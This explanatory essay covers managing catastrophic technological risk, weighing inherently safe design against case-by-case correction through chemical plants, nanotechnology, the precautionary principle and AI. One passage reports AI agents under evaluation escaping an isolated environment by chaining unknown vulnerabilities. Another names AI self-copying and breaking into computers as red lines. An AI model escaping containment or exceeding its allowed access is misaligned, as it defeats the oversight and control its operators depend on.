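# Managing catastrophic technological risk: designing systems that cannot cause large-scale harm, or correcting harms case by case

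## Two kinds of harm and two ways to pursue safety

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or unforeseen side effects, does damage from which humanity could not recover. Most technologies do more limited harm. Cars, ladders, solvents and boilers injure people every day, and others treat the victims, pay compensation, work out what went wrong and change the design. A few technologies, such as engineered pathogens or nuclear arsenals, could in principle harm nearly everyone at once, which might leave no one to respond in this way. The question is whether to address that danger by building systems that cannot cause large-scale harm, by correcting harms as they occur, or by protecting the world around the systems.

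### Hazard, risk and the means of reducing them

A hazard is a property or state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has occurred yet. Engineers who run industrial plants tend to use the word narrowly. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives the examples of a lawn mower's spinning blade, a cylinder of compressed air, petrol and the toxicity of chlorine gas. The United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR) uses the word more broadly. Its definition in *Hazard* includes human activities as hazards and social and economic disruption as harms, but excludes armed conflict.

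Risk, unlike hazard, includes the likelihood of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. They expressed this as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero.

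Inherent safety works on the top of that fraction. Designers remove the hazard or shrink it so far that little harm can result even when things go wrong. Added protection works on the bottom, using alarms, barriers, filters and procedures to control a hazard that remains. Hendershot uses a mower as an example. A string trimmer does away with the sharp blade altogether. If the blade stays, a metal deck keeps feet away from it without anyone having to act, a "dead man" switch disengages it when the operator lets go of the handle, and steel-toed shoes help if people remember to wear them. The earlier options are usually more reliable. Engineers who follow the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, work down a similar list. They can rate a mishap as "Eliminated" only when the hazard is no longer present, regardless of how much training, warning or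 protective equipment they add.

Case-by-case mitigation starts from a particular observed or foreseeable harm and corrects it through repair, rules, liability and compensation. The correction may well be a new alarm or a new design.

An individual adverse impact is harm to particular people or places that leaves the rest of society able to help, compensate and learn. A global-scale risk is the chance of harm that reaches most of humanity, or the systems it depends on, and that may be irreversible. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of dangers from AI, makes a similar distinction between harms to individual persons and "societal-scale" harms to an entire society. Societal-scale harm is a broader category than global-scale risk, because it includes harm to a single society that others can still help. *TASRA* also counts harms to individuals as societal when they are widespread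 enough. If enough small harms add up to a large one, the two kinds of harm may differ only in size.

### What differs besides size

Some harms are independent of one another. A fall from a ladder in Lisbon does not make a fall in Osaka more likely, so in any given week people who could help far outnumber the injured. Harms occur together when they share a cause, such as a common part, supplier or piece of software. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a "monoculture" in which hundreds of applications depend on one AI model, so a bias in the model affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

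Some harms also spread without further help. A chlorine cloud, by contrast, thins as it drifts, and the amount in the tank limits the damage. One of Hendershot's design strategies uses this limit by keeping so little dangerous material on site that losing all of it would do no significant damage. The strategy fails against anything that copies itself, since a few escaped organisms can become billions. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, class genetically modified organisms as a public risk of global harm and regard harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better characterised. Many biologists would dispute that view of modified crops, and the contrast with nuclear energy is easier to defend for an engineered pathogen than for a variety of maize.

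Two disasters of the same size can differ in whether they are reversible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The losses struck together and spread by themselves, but people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but the distinction here depends on whether society can recover. Taleb and colleagues borrow the word "ruin" from probability theory for a total and irreversible loss that later gains cannot make up for.

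Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. In a chemical plant, milder chemicals reduce the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the whole by "ability to cope", which is zero for a permanent catastrophe, so the risk becomes infinite. They present the equation as notional, so dividing by zero in it proves nothing, but the practical observation behind it is sound. Hospitals, courts, accident investigators and neighbouring countries can limit the harm from an ordinary accident because they are outside the damage, whereas a global disaster could destroy them too.

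Hacker and colleagues draw a similar list from the study of systemic risk in finance and other fields: scale, collective harms that exceed the sum of individual ones, possible irreversibility, and failures that cascade. They don't list the availability of outside help as a separate criterion. In banking, where much of the theory began, a government has usually been available to help.

### The same expected toll, twice

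Suppose that technology A kills 10,000 people a year in accidents that kill one person each. Technology B has never hurt anybody, but each year it operates, it has a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Eight billion divided by 800,000 is 10,000, so the expected deaths per year are equal. If risk is probability times consequence, A and B are equally risky.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that formula misleading because it equates a rare, huge harm with a frequent, small one. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and use the list to draw a curve showing how likely the damage is to exceed any given level. For A, the curve stays close to 1 up to about 9,700 deaths and falls almost to zero by 10,300. For B, it stays at 1 in 800,000 all the way up to eight billion deaths. The expected toll is the area under the curve, which is the same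 for both, so it doesn't reflect the difference in shape. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most likely toll in a given year | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly toll | 100 | 8.9 million |
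| Chance of a century without a death | effectively nil | 99.99% |

A produces evidence about its safety every day. If its makers found a way to cut deaths by a tenth, the count would fall by 1,000 the next year, far more than chance could explain. B produces no such evidence. If its true yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 8,000, a hundred times worse, the probability of fifty years without a disaster would still be 99.4%, against 99.994% for the original figure. Nobody could tell the two apart from the record. Using the record alone, it would take about 2.4 million years without a disaster to establish with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 1 in 800,000. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, guidance on disaster risk, recommends that planners consider what could occur as well as what has occurred. The example also understates the difficulty of assessing B, because it assumes the probability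 is known. For a real technology of this kind, the figure would come from models and argument, and it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without the record revealing the mistake.

Liability also affects A and B differently. At a payout of $1 million per death, insurers would owe A's victims about $10 billion a year and could predict the total to within 2% in most years, so the makers could include it in the price. A fair premium for B would also be $10 billion a year, but the claim would be $8,000 trillion, many times the yearly output of the world economy, and nobody would be alive to pay or collect it. Liability therefore adds almost no reason for B's makers to be careful beyond their own wish to stay alive.

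Every accident with A leaves wreckage, usually witnesses, and always other people who can apply the lesson to the next machine. B can have only one accident, and nobody can learn from it, so people must learn what they can about B beforehand, from theory, experiments or smaller mishaps.

None of this proves that B is worse. Over a century, A is practically certain to kill about a million people, while B will very probably kill no one, even though the risk recurs every year. An official with a fixed budget could defend spending it on A. Those who rank B as worse usually add a value judgement, either that killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing, or that ruin removes every chance to repair the harm. The differences in evidence, insurance and learning hold whether or not one accepts that judgement.

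### What safety engineers set out to prevent

System safety, the discipline of finding hazards across a whole system before an accident happens, became widespread in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. Its practitioners concentrated on physical harm to people and property, and later to the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this focus in *Risk of What?*. Nearly everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, and investigators can see and measure it. Systems then were also simpler and mostly separate from one another, which limited what any of them could do to society as a whole.

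Government bodies and research organisations now want AI safety work to cover discrimination, misinformation and damage to democratic institutions. Fearnley and colleagues would include psychological harm as well as physical harm, but exclude systemic harms. They argue that existing methods of identifying and rating risks cannot handle systemic harms, and that including them would make "safety" mean the absence of almost anything undesirable.

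That dispute concerns the kind of harm, but differences in the size of harm also cause problems, even when all the harms are physical. The top category on the Department of Defense's severity scale, "Catastrophic", begins at one death or a loss of $10 million, so a single accident with A and the end of humanity through B would receive the same rating. For mishaps with a probability below about one in a million, the risk matrix even assigns the same "Medium" level to a death and an injury that causes one lost day of work. The scale makes sense for a truck or a missile launcher, and programmes can adapt it with formal approval. But apart from separating reversible from irreversible environmental damage, the scale as written gives an engineer no way to record what sets B apart.

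### A range of approaches, and three positions

Inherent safety and case-by-case mitigation are two ends of a range, and most real systems fall between them. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Engineers usually use several together. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, illustrates why with the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

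The two approaches can also lead to each other. After car makers introduced air bags on a large scale, the bags seriously injured and sometimes killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have done so. Hendershot recounts that parents were told to seat children in the back, some owners got permission to disable the bags, and engineers then designed less forceful ones. Correcting particular harms led to a safer design, but only after people had been injured or killed.

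There are three main positions on how to manage global-scale risk. Some people think designers should build systems that cannot cause large-scale harm, because nobody can correct such harm afterwards. Others think people know too little in advance to do this well, and should find and fix particular harms as they go. A third group thinks the danger lies outside the technology itself, in who can obtain it and how well everyone else can withstand its effects, and would focus on building defences there.

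Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether anybody can recognise a global-scale hazard before it does damage. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants to replace ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. This was inherently safer design by Hendershot's definition, and it worked for the hazards the designers had in mind. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet. Scientists noticed in time for governments to begin phasing out CFCs, and the three camps would disagree about how far to count on such luck again. They also disagree about whether small accidents resemble large ones closely enough to help people understand them, and whether engineers can remove a system's capacity for great harm and keep it useful. Other disputes are about how much good people forgo while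 waiting for proof of safety, and whether a safe version of a technology protects anyone when somebody else can build the dangerous one.

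## The case for systems that cannot cause large-scale harm

People who want designers to remove a technology's capacity for large-scale harm can put their case in four steps.

1. Ruin allows no second attempt. If a technology destroys the society that uses it, nobody remains to repair the damage or redesign the machine.
2. Small chances accumulate. A society that accepts a small chance of ruin every year, or with every new technology, will probably meet ruin eventually.
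3. Nobody can finish the list of ways a complicated system might do harm, but designers can sometimes put a ceiling on how much harm it could do, whatever the cause.
4. So where ruin is possible, designers should set that ceiling below ruin rather than try to block every route to it.

The claim about second attempts is true by definition. The claims about accumulation and ceilings need more support, and both hold only under certain conditions.

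### How small chances add up

If the chance of ruin in each period is p, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)^n. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 90% over a century and about 37% over 1,000 years. The number of technologies matters as much as the number of years. Twenty independent technologies, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing ruin, would reduce the chance of survival to about 37% in fifty years.

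Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They point out that a "one-off" risk is rarely taken only once, because someone who accepts a risk on the grounds that it is small has no reason to refuse the next one of the same size.

The formula assumes that p is constant, that each period is independent of the others, and that p is known. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.1% a year for the first century and halves every century after that. Then the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. A society that keeps getting safer fast enough can therefore accept some risk and still probably avoid ruin forever. Uncertainty about p also changes the result. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, its average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises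 to 57%, because there is a 50% chance that no risk exists.

A constant risk accumulates over time, which gives designers a reason to prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year. One team adds alarms and barriers that cut the yearly chance to 0.01%. Another team redesigns the technology so that it cannot cause ruin, but there is a 5% chance that the redesign fails and the new version is as dangerous as the old one.

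| Chance of survival after | Original design | Added protection | Redesign with a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 36.8% | 95.0% |

Added protection makes the danger accumulate ten times more slowly. With the redesign, the chance of ruin never rises above 5%, because it depends only on whether the team made a mistake at the start. But if a sloppier redesign had a 20% chance of containing a mistake, added protection would give better odds for roughly the first 1,800 years.

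Taleb and colleagues make a stronger claim than the argument requires. They say that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs any finite benefit. But refusing a technology can also carry some chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic that the technology would have stopped. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the calculation cannot show which is better. They try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That record shows that everyday natural changes are safe, but it is weak evidence about rare events, and they acknowledge that it includes mass extinctions. The argument still works if ruin is extremely bad rather than infinitely bad, though the benefits of a technology then still count.

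### Open-ended lists and ceilings

Computer programs show most clearly why nobody can finish a list of possible harms. A program is unsafe if a single input makes it do something it must never do, and anyone who has that input can confirm this by running the program. But no finite number of harmless inputs shows that the program is safe, because an untested input might still cause harm. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, connect this to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can predict what every program will do. They show that a better search finds more flaws for the same effort, but there will always be infinitely many flawed programs in which it finds none.

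Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment.

Turing's theorem concerns methods that must work for every program. Designers have an easier task because they can choose to write only programs they know how to analyse. Kang and Kim accept that a proof can establish safety where tests cannot.

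Engineers who work with physical equipment face a similar difficulty without the theorem. They can list causes of accidents, such as corrosion, pump failure and operator error, but they can't be sure the list is complete. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* notes that engineers take many precautions to limit the damage from causes they haven't identified. A ceiling on harm also limits damage from unidentified causes. A tank that holds five kilograms of toxic gas cannot release more than that, whatever causes the leak.

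However, that ceiling applies to only one kind of harm. Hendershot insists that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Engineers can replace a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide has to be hot and under high pressure, which creates other dangers. CFC refrigerants limited poisonings and fires in the kitchen but put no limit on damage to the ozone layer. So the third step of the argument is sound for harms that designers know how to measure, but weaker for harms that nobody has thought of.

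Limiting the total amount of a substance protects better against unforeseen harm than choosing one that is supposedly harmless. A few tonnes of CFCs, for example, would have done no noticeable damage to the ozone layer, even with nobody aware of the danger. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading pollution across many unrelated substances for much the same reason. Harm often rises faster than the dose, so a substance that seems safe in small amounts may be harmful in large ones.

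### What a chemical plant does not contain

The idea took practical form in the chemical industry. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in England, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) credits that accident with inspiring Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British company ICI. In 1977 Kletz gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published the following year (AIChE, 2012). He argued that engineers should eliminate hazards where they can instead of relying on equipment and procedures to manage them. People had long done this without naming it, for example by building a village on high ground instead of protecting it from the river with dikes.

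Hendershot describes four strategies that engineers use to find such designs.

- **Minimise.** Keep less of the dangerous material. A European company used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. Its engineers developed a unit that made phosgene on demand and fed it straight into the next process.
- **Substitute.** Use something less dangerous. Manufacturers once made acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, from acetylene, carbon monoxide and other hazardous chemicals. Most now start from propylene, which is still flammable but avoids several of the other dangers.
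- **Moderate.** Keep the material but use it in a milder form or under milder conditions. When one plant switched from pure ammonia to a 28% solution in water, the distance a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak fell by a factor of up to ten.
- **Simplify.** Remove complications that lead people into mistakes. Hendershot once worked in a plant where the controls and equipment had the same confusing arrangement as a badly designed kitchen stove.

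Minimising the amount of hazardous material sets the most reliable limit on how bad an accident can be, because material that isn't there can't be released. Simplifying a system makes accidents rarer but may leave the worst one as bad as before.

Kletz later applied his principle to Bhopal, the Indian city where a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The chemical was an intermediate that the company stored for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, Kletz observed that the operators could have used it as soon as they made it. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

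Where a hazard remains, engineers rank the protections around it by how much has to go right for them to work, an order often called the hierarchy of controls. A lawn mower's metal deck is a passive protection, its "dead man" switch is an active one, and the operator's steel-toed shoes are a procedural one. In a chemical plant, a passive protection might be a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure a runaway reaction could reach. Passive protections rely on physical principles, but they restrict designers more and aren't always feasible, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

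Kletz was writing about industrial accidents, and even Bhopal left most of the world unharmed and able to respond. His principle of keeping less hazardous material also applies to global-scale risk when the danger depends on how much of something people keep, but it needs changing when that thing can replicate.

### Machines that cannot run away

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny self-copying machines that would build products molecule by molecule. People began to worry about "grey goo", a swarm of these machines consuming everything around it.

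In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler answered this worry in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't need machines that can move about, use natural resources or mutate. Leaving out each ability helps prevent grey goo. A machine that can't move can't reach fresh material, and if it can't use natural resources, it couldn't build copies of itself from that material anyway. Without mutation, it can't evolve either ability later.

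The alternative was a desktop factory in which fixed nanoscale tools would join small parts into larger ones. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release about the paper, compares a tool removed from this factory to a light bulb removed from its socket. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, added that systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient. If he is right, builders would have little commercial reason to choose the dangerous design. But nobody has built either kind of machine, so the comparison between the two designs is theoretical.

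In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004) proposed a "broadcast architecture" for machines that can copy themselves, but not independently. The plans stay in one central computer, whereas living things and most earlier designs for self-copying machines carry a complete set of their own plans. The computer sends out instructions, for example as pressure waves, and a large number of simple constructors carry them out as they arrive. The constructors can copy themselves only while the instructions continue. Cells work in a similar way. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without storing the plans.

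Freitas and Merkle also describe a "vitamin architecture", in which the machines need an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. Both men helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, voluntary rules for nanotechnology. The guidelines recommend broadcast control, artificial vitamins, and encrypting any blueprint a machine carries, so that a copying error scrambles the whole plan instead of producing a slightly different machine. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but noted that people could relax them with experience, as biologists had relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA.

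### Where to insist on it

Removing hazards can be expensive and make a technology less useful, so somebody has to decide when to require it. Taleb and colleagues propose a version of the precautionary principle under which, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment across the world, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The people who propose the action must supply the evidence. For local harm, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management, in which people weigh costs against benefits and learn from past data.

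They separate the two cases by asking whether damage in one place could spread through the whole system, which they think scientists can often determine without calculating how likely the damage is. They treat vaccination and a small amount of nuclear power as ordinary risks, but would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power on a very large scale. They also apply it to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas.

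The test is harder to apply than it sounds. Many harmless things spread, including most new plant varieties, so someone also has to judge how the thing that spreads could cause ruin and how plausible that mechanism is. This brings back much of the uncertainty that the test was supposed to avoid.

Taleb and colleagues also distrust elaborate design. They say engineers can't anticipate all the conditions a complex system will meet, and cite an attempt to modernise air traffic control that cost $3–6 billion and changed nothing, because nobody could evaluate the risks of switching to the new system. They would rather remove a dangerous activity, or put barriers between parts of a system, than add something new to counteract the danger. Minimising fits this advice well, but substitution fits less well because it introduces something new, as the makers of CFCs did.

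### Making safe AI instead of making AI safe

In *AI*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Stuart Russell (2024) argued that the phrase "making AI safe" is a trap because it implies that somebody else will supply the systems and safety researchers must then find a way to control them. He compared this to being told to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. Russell wants developers to build AI systems from parts they understand, combined in ways they can analyse, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power plants.

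He has since repeated the point about current systems, saying in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) that adding safety afterwards doesn't work, particularly for models trained on vast amounts of text. He contrasts AI companies with nuclear plants in Europe, which he says must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. With a one in 10 million chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 99.99%.

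Russell asks developers to show that their systems will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. He doesn't ask for proof that a system is safe in every respect, because "safe" is too vague and depends on the setting. When asked about proposals to slow AI development in NDTV's interview *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this requirement to a barrier across a track. However slowly developers were moving, they could pass the barrier only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties.

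Russell is right that people who choose how to build a system have more options than people who receive it finished. But that doesn't show that anyone can build a useful AI system the way Russell wants. He also told his audience that developers who did their job properly wouldn't have to do any testing. That goes too far even for aircraft, which manufacturers understand well but still test, because a design can contain mistakes and a factory can fail to follow it.

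### Four meanings of "cannot"

When people say that a system "cannot" cause a disaster, they may mean quite different things.

Some systems lack the capacity for large-scale harm. A small tank doesn't contain enough gas to poison a town, and that remains true even if the alarm fails. But designers may remove the wrong capacity. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* describes two hypothetical desktop factories that can make the same range of products. One makes its own tiny building blocks from acetylene, while the other can only assemble blocks that someone supplies. The assembler would be easier to turn into a self-copying machine because its job is simpler. Yet the factory that makes its own blocks would be more useful to a hostile government trying to acquire advanced nanotechnology, and a ban on self-replication would allow it while stopping the assembler. The example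 applies more to deliberate abuse than to accidents, since both factories need supplies that they can't find in the wild.

In other cases the system has the capacity but lacks a necessary input, such as broadcast instructions or an artificial vitamin. This protection fails if someone else provides the input or the environment contains a substitute. Under central control, anyone who takes over the transmitter can also command all the constructors at once. Encryption may keep strangers out, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to cause harm.

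A process can also limit itself, but only under certain conditions. In many nuclear reactors, the chain reaction slows down as the fuel gets hotter, which counteracts a surge in power. But the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, and it can melt if cooling fails. Taleb and colleagues describe a similar limit in biology. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has less chance to spread, so evolution tends to favour milder strains. But a pathogen that moves from animals to people may be much deadlier in its new host.

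Finally, a proof may rule out the outcome. A proof covers cases that nobody has tested, so it directly addresses the open-ended list. But it applies only to a mathematical description of the system, which may be wrong about the hardware, and to the specified outcomes, which may leave out a harm. Kang and Kim accept that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

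Deliberate misuse is a problem for all four. A design can limit what one machine does without preventing anyone from altering it or building another. A factory that can't copy itself can still make weapons. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit dangerous self-replicating machines, but they worried more about nanotechnology weapons, because these would be easier to build and attract more investment. They thought arms control was the answer to those weapons.

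Russell has a similar worry about AI models that anyone can download. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he warns that users can remove the safeguards and use the models to develop biological weapons. Since nobody can stop software from spreading, he would put permanent safety locks in the chips that run it.

Restricting who may build a technology also creates risks. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* accepts that some restriction is probably necessary, but warns that too much would encourage people to develop the technology in secret. Inspectors could not then check whether the secret version had the safe design.

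## The case for correcting harms one at a time

Anyone who wants to restrict dangerous techniques has to tell them apart from useful ones. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) thought nobody could keep the two apart for long. He knew the dangerous kind well, since a computer he created had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb and he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

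### Von Neumann and the search for safe channels

Von Neumann started from the problem of global-scale risk. For nearly two centuries, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Faster machines and communications mostly let people do larger things in the same time, rather than finish sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. By 1955 the largest things people could do, such as fight a nuclear war, affected the whole Earth, and there was no more room to expand.

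Von Neumann considered banning the most dangerous technologies and rejected the idea. He thought science and technology were so interdependent that a ban would eventually have to stop all progress. Governments had managed to keep military research separate from open research for perhaps five years at a time, and a ban on a world-threatening technology would have to last much longer. It would also have to cover every country, because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. If nations ever created an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban, they would already have settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before a disaster.

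Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he wasn't confident that people's revulsion against it would last. The remaining safeguard was what he called "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wrote that anyone looking for automatically safe channels for progress would be frustrated, and that the only possible safety was relative and came from day-to-day judgement.

The history of CFCs counts against part of this argument. Governments agreed to phase out this harmful family of chemicals, and people did not have to give up refrigeration. But CFCs were an easier case than nuclear weapons, because manufacturers could find substitutes and no army stood to gain much by cheating. Von Neumann was also writing about whole branches of technology. Within a single design, engineers can sometimes separate the useful from the harmful, as when they made phosgene on demand instead of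 storing it by the ton.

His own solution relies heavily on the decisions being correct. Small chances of ruin add up over a long sequence of decisions, just as they do over many years. He took some comfort from humanity's record of surviving similar tests, but that record could not include a failure, because nobody would have survived to write it down. He had better grounds for warning that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. His own prediction that people would begin controlling the climate on a vast scale within a few decades was wrong.

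The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reads the essay as an argument about technology in general. He agrees that people have handled the problems surprisingly well so far, and says he would probably leave them to future generations if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon. He worries that such AI could create new problems faster than people can adjust to them.

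### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against relying on prevention in general, because harms are hard to predict. He had recently argued that trying to eliminate risk was itself dangerous when, in 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to prove him wrong, but he defended his view in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*.

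He opposed the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. If people can't act until they know how things will turn out, he argued, they can't do anything new, and the steam engine would never have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and people find the faults by using them and then build safer ones. Fewer trials therefore leave more faults uncorrected.

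Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, and resilience, which means being able to respond to an unexpected harm and recover. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky explain that to anticipate a harm, people must know what it will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. To be resilient, they need resources that suit many purposes, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and good organisation. For example, spare hospital beds can help after an earthquake or during an epidemic, while a vaccine against one virus helps only if that virus arrives.

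Prevention also has an opportunity cost. Reason's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Wildavsky, describes how he emphasized that money spent on eliminating a remote risk can't be spent on dangers that nobody expected. Suppose a government can list 100 possible dangers and five will happen, but it can't tell which five. Preventing all 100 at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, while repairing the damage from five at $100 million each would cost $500 million.

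Preventing all 100 dangers would cost $1 billion. Waiting would cost $500 million and leave another $500 million for dangers that weren't on the list. But if one of the five would do $10 billion of damage, waiting would cost $10.4 billion and prevention would be much cheaper. If one of them would cause ruin, no repair budget would be large enough.

Wildavsky thought some preventive measures could also increase danger. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he warned that banning slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use might lead people to replace them with chemicals they knew much less about. He added that rules requiring today's safest practice stop people from finding a safer one. In the letter he argued that guarding against every conceivable risk would raise costs until small organisations could no longer compete. He thought fewer things would then go wrong, but large organisations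 would all respond to a surprise in the same way and with fewer resources, so the surprise would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

He therefore wanted variety. In energy, this meant using several sources so that people could cope if one failed. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. Taleb and colleagues, who start from the danger of ruin, similarly distinguish between using a little nuclear power and using a great deal of it.

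Wildavsky said that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, and that they should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms. Nine years later, in *Searching for Safety*, he still thought that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though resilience was usually better. His disagreement with supporters of inherent safety is therefore largely about how often to choose prevention over resilience.

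He was less willing to accept caution for its own sake. He argued that a risk estimate already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so someone who then says "let's be conservative" is counting the severity twice. This objection is fair if the estimate gave ruin its full weight. But an estimate that only multiplies probability by the number of deaths may leave out the loss of all future generations, and adding that loss isn't double counting.

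Martin Katzman (1988), in a review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, mostly agreed with the book but questioned its claim that wealthier societies are safer. Katzman thought this was true on average, but not necessarily among places that were already rich. People in Utah, for example, lived much longer than people in Nevada, though Utah was poorer. He also suggested preventing accidents involving familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic, and building general emergency capacity for unfamiliar ones, whose failures are hard to predict. That advice doesn't help much with an unfamiliar technology that could cause ruin, since emergency services might not survive to respond.

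### How a correction happens

Suppose a company starts selling a new kind of electric heater.

1. **Limited exposure.** The company sells a few thousand heaters in one country.
2. **Incident.** One of them catches fire and destroys a kitchen.
3. **Investigation.** Fire officers examine the wreckage and find that the thermostat jammed.
4. **Correction.** The company recalls the heaters and fits a thermostat that switches off when it fails.
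5. **Diffusion.** A standards body requires the new thermostat, and other manufacturers adopt it before their own heaters catch fire.

The process can break down at any stage. If the company sells ten million heaters in the first month, many kitchens may burn before anyone finds the fault. If it hides the investigation, its competitors will repeat the mistake. *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford's essay on the philosophy of safety, emphasises that to learn from accidents, people need reporting systems and openness. US aviation regulators, for instance, encourage anonymous reports and can be more lenient towards people who report their own violations.

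For the process to work, somebody must notice the harm. Crawford points out that people can't see or feel X-rays, and at first nobody guessed that they were dangerous. Many X-ray technicians eventually had to have their hands amputated.

People must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that causes 50 extra cases of an illness a year. If a group that size would normally have one case a year, doctors will probably notice quickly. But if the illness is a heart attack and the group would normally have 1,000 a year, the number could easily vary by 50 through chance alone, so doctors would need a controlled trial or many more patients to detect the drug's effect.

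The harm must appear quickly compared with how fast the technology spreads. If a product starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every year, an injury that takes one year to develop will appear when there are 2,000 users, and one that takes fifteen years will appear when there are about 33 million. By then, many users may already have damage that hasn't shown up yet, and withdrawing the product won't help them.

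Finally, the harm must have a limit. A trial with a few heaters is small because a fire in one kitchen can't spread to other countries. Releasing a few engineered organisms might not be a small trial, because they can multiply.

Even if all these conditions hold, someone needs a reason to make the correction. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned early on that bacteria could become resistant, but doctors still prescribed antibiotics far too often.

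### Making the injurer pay

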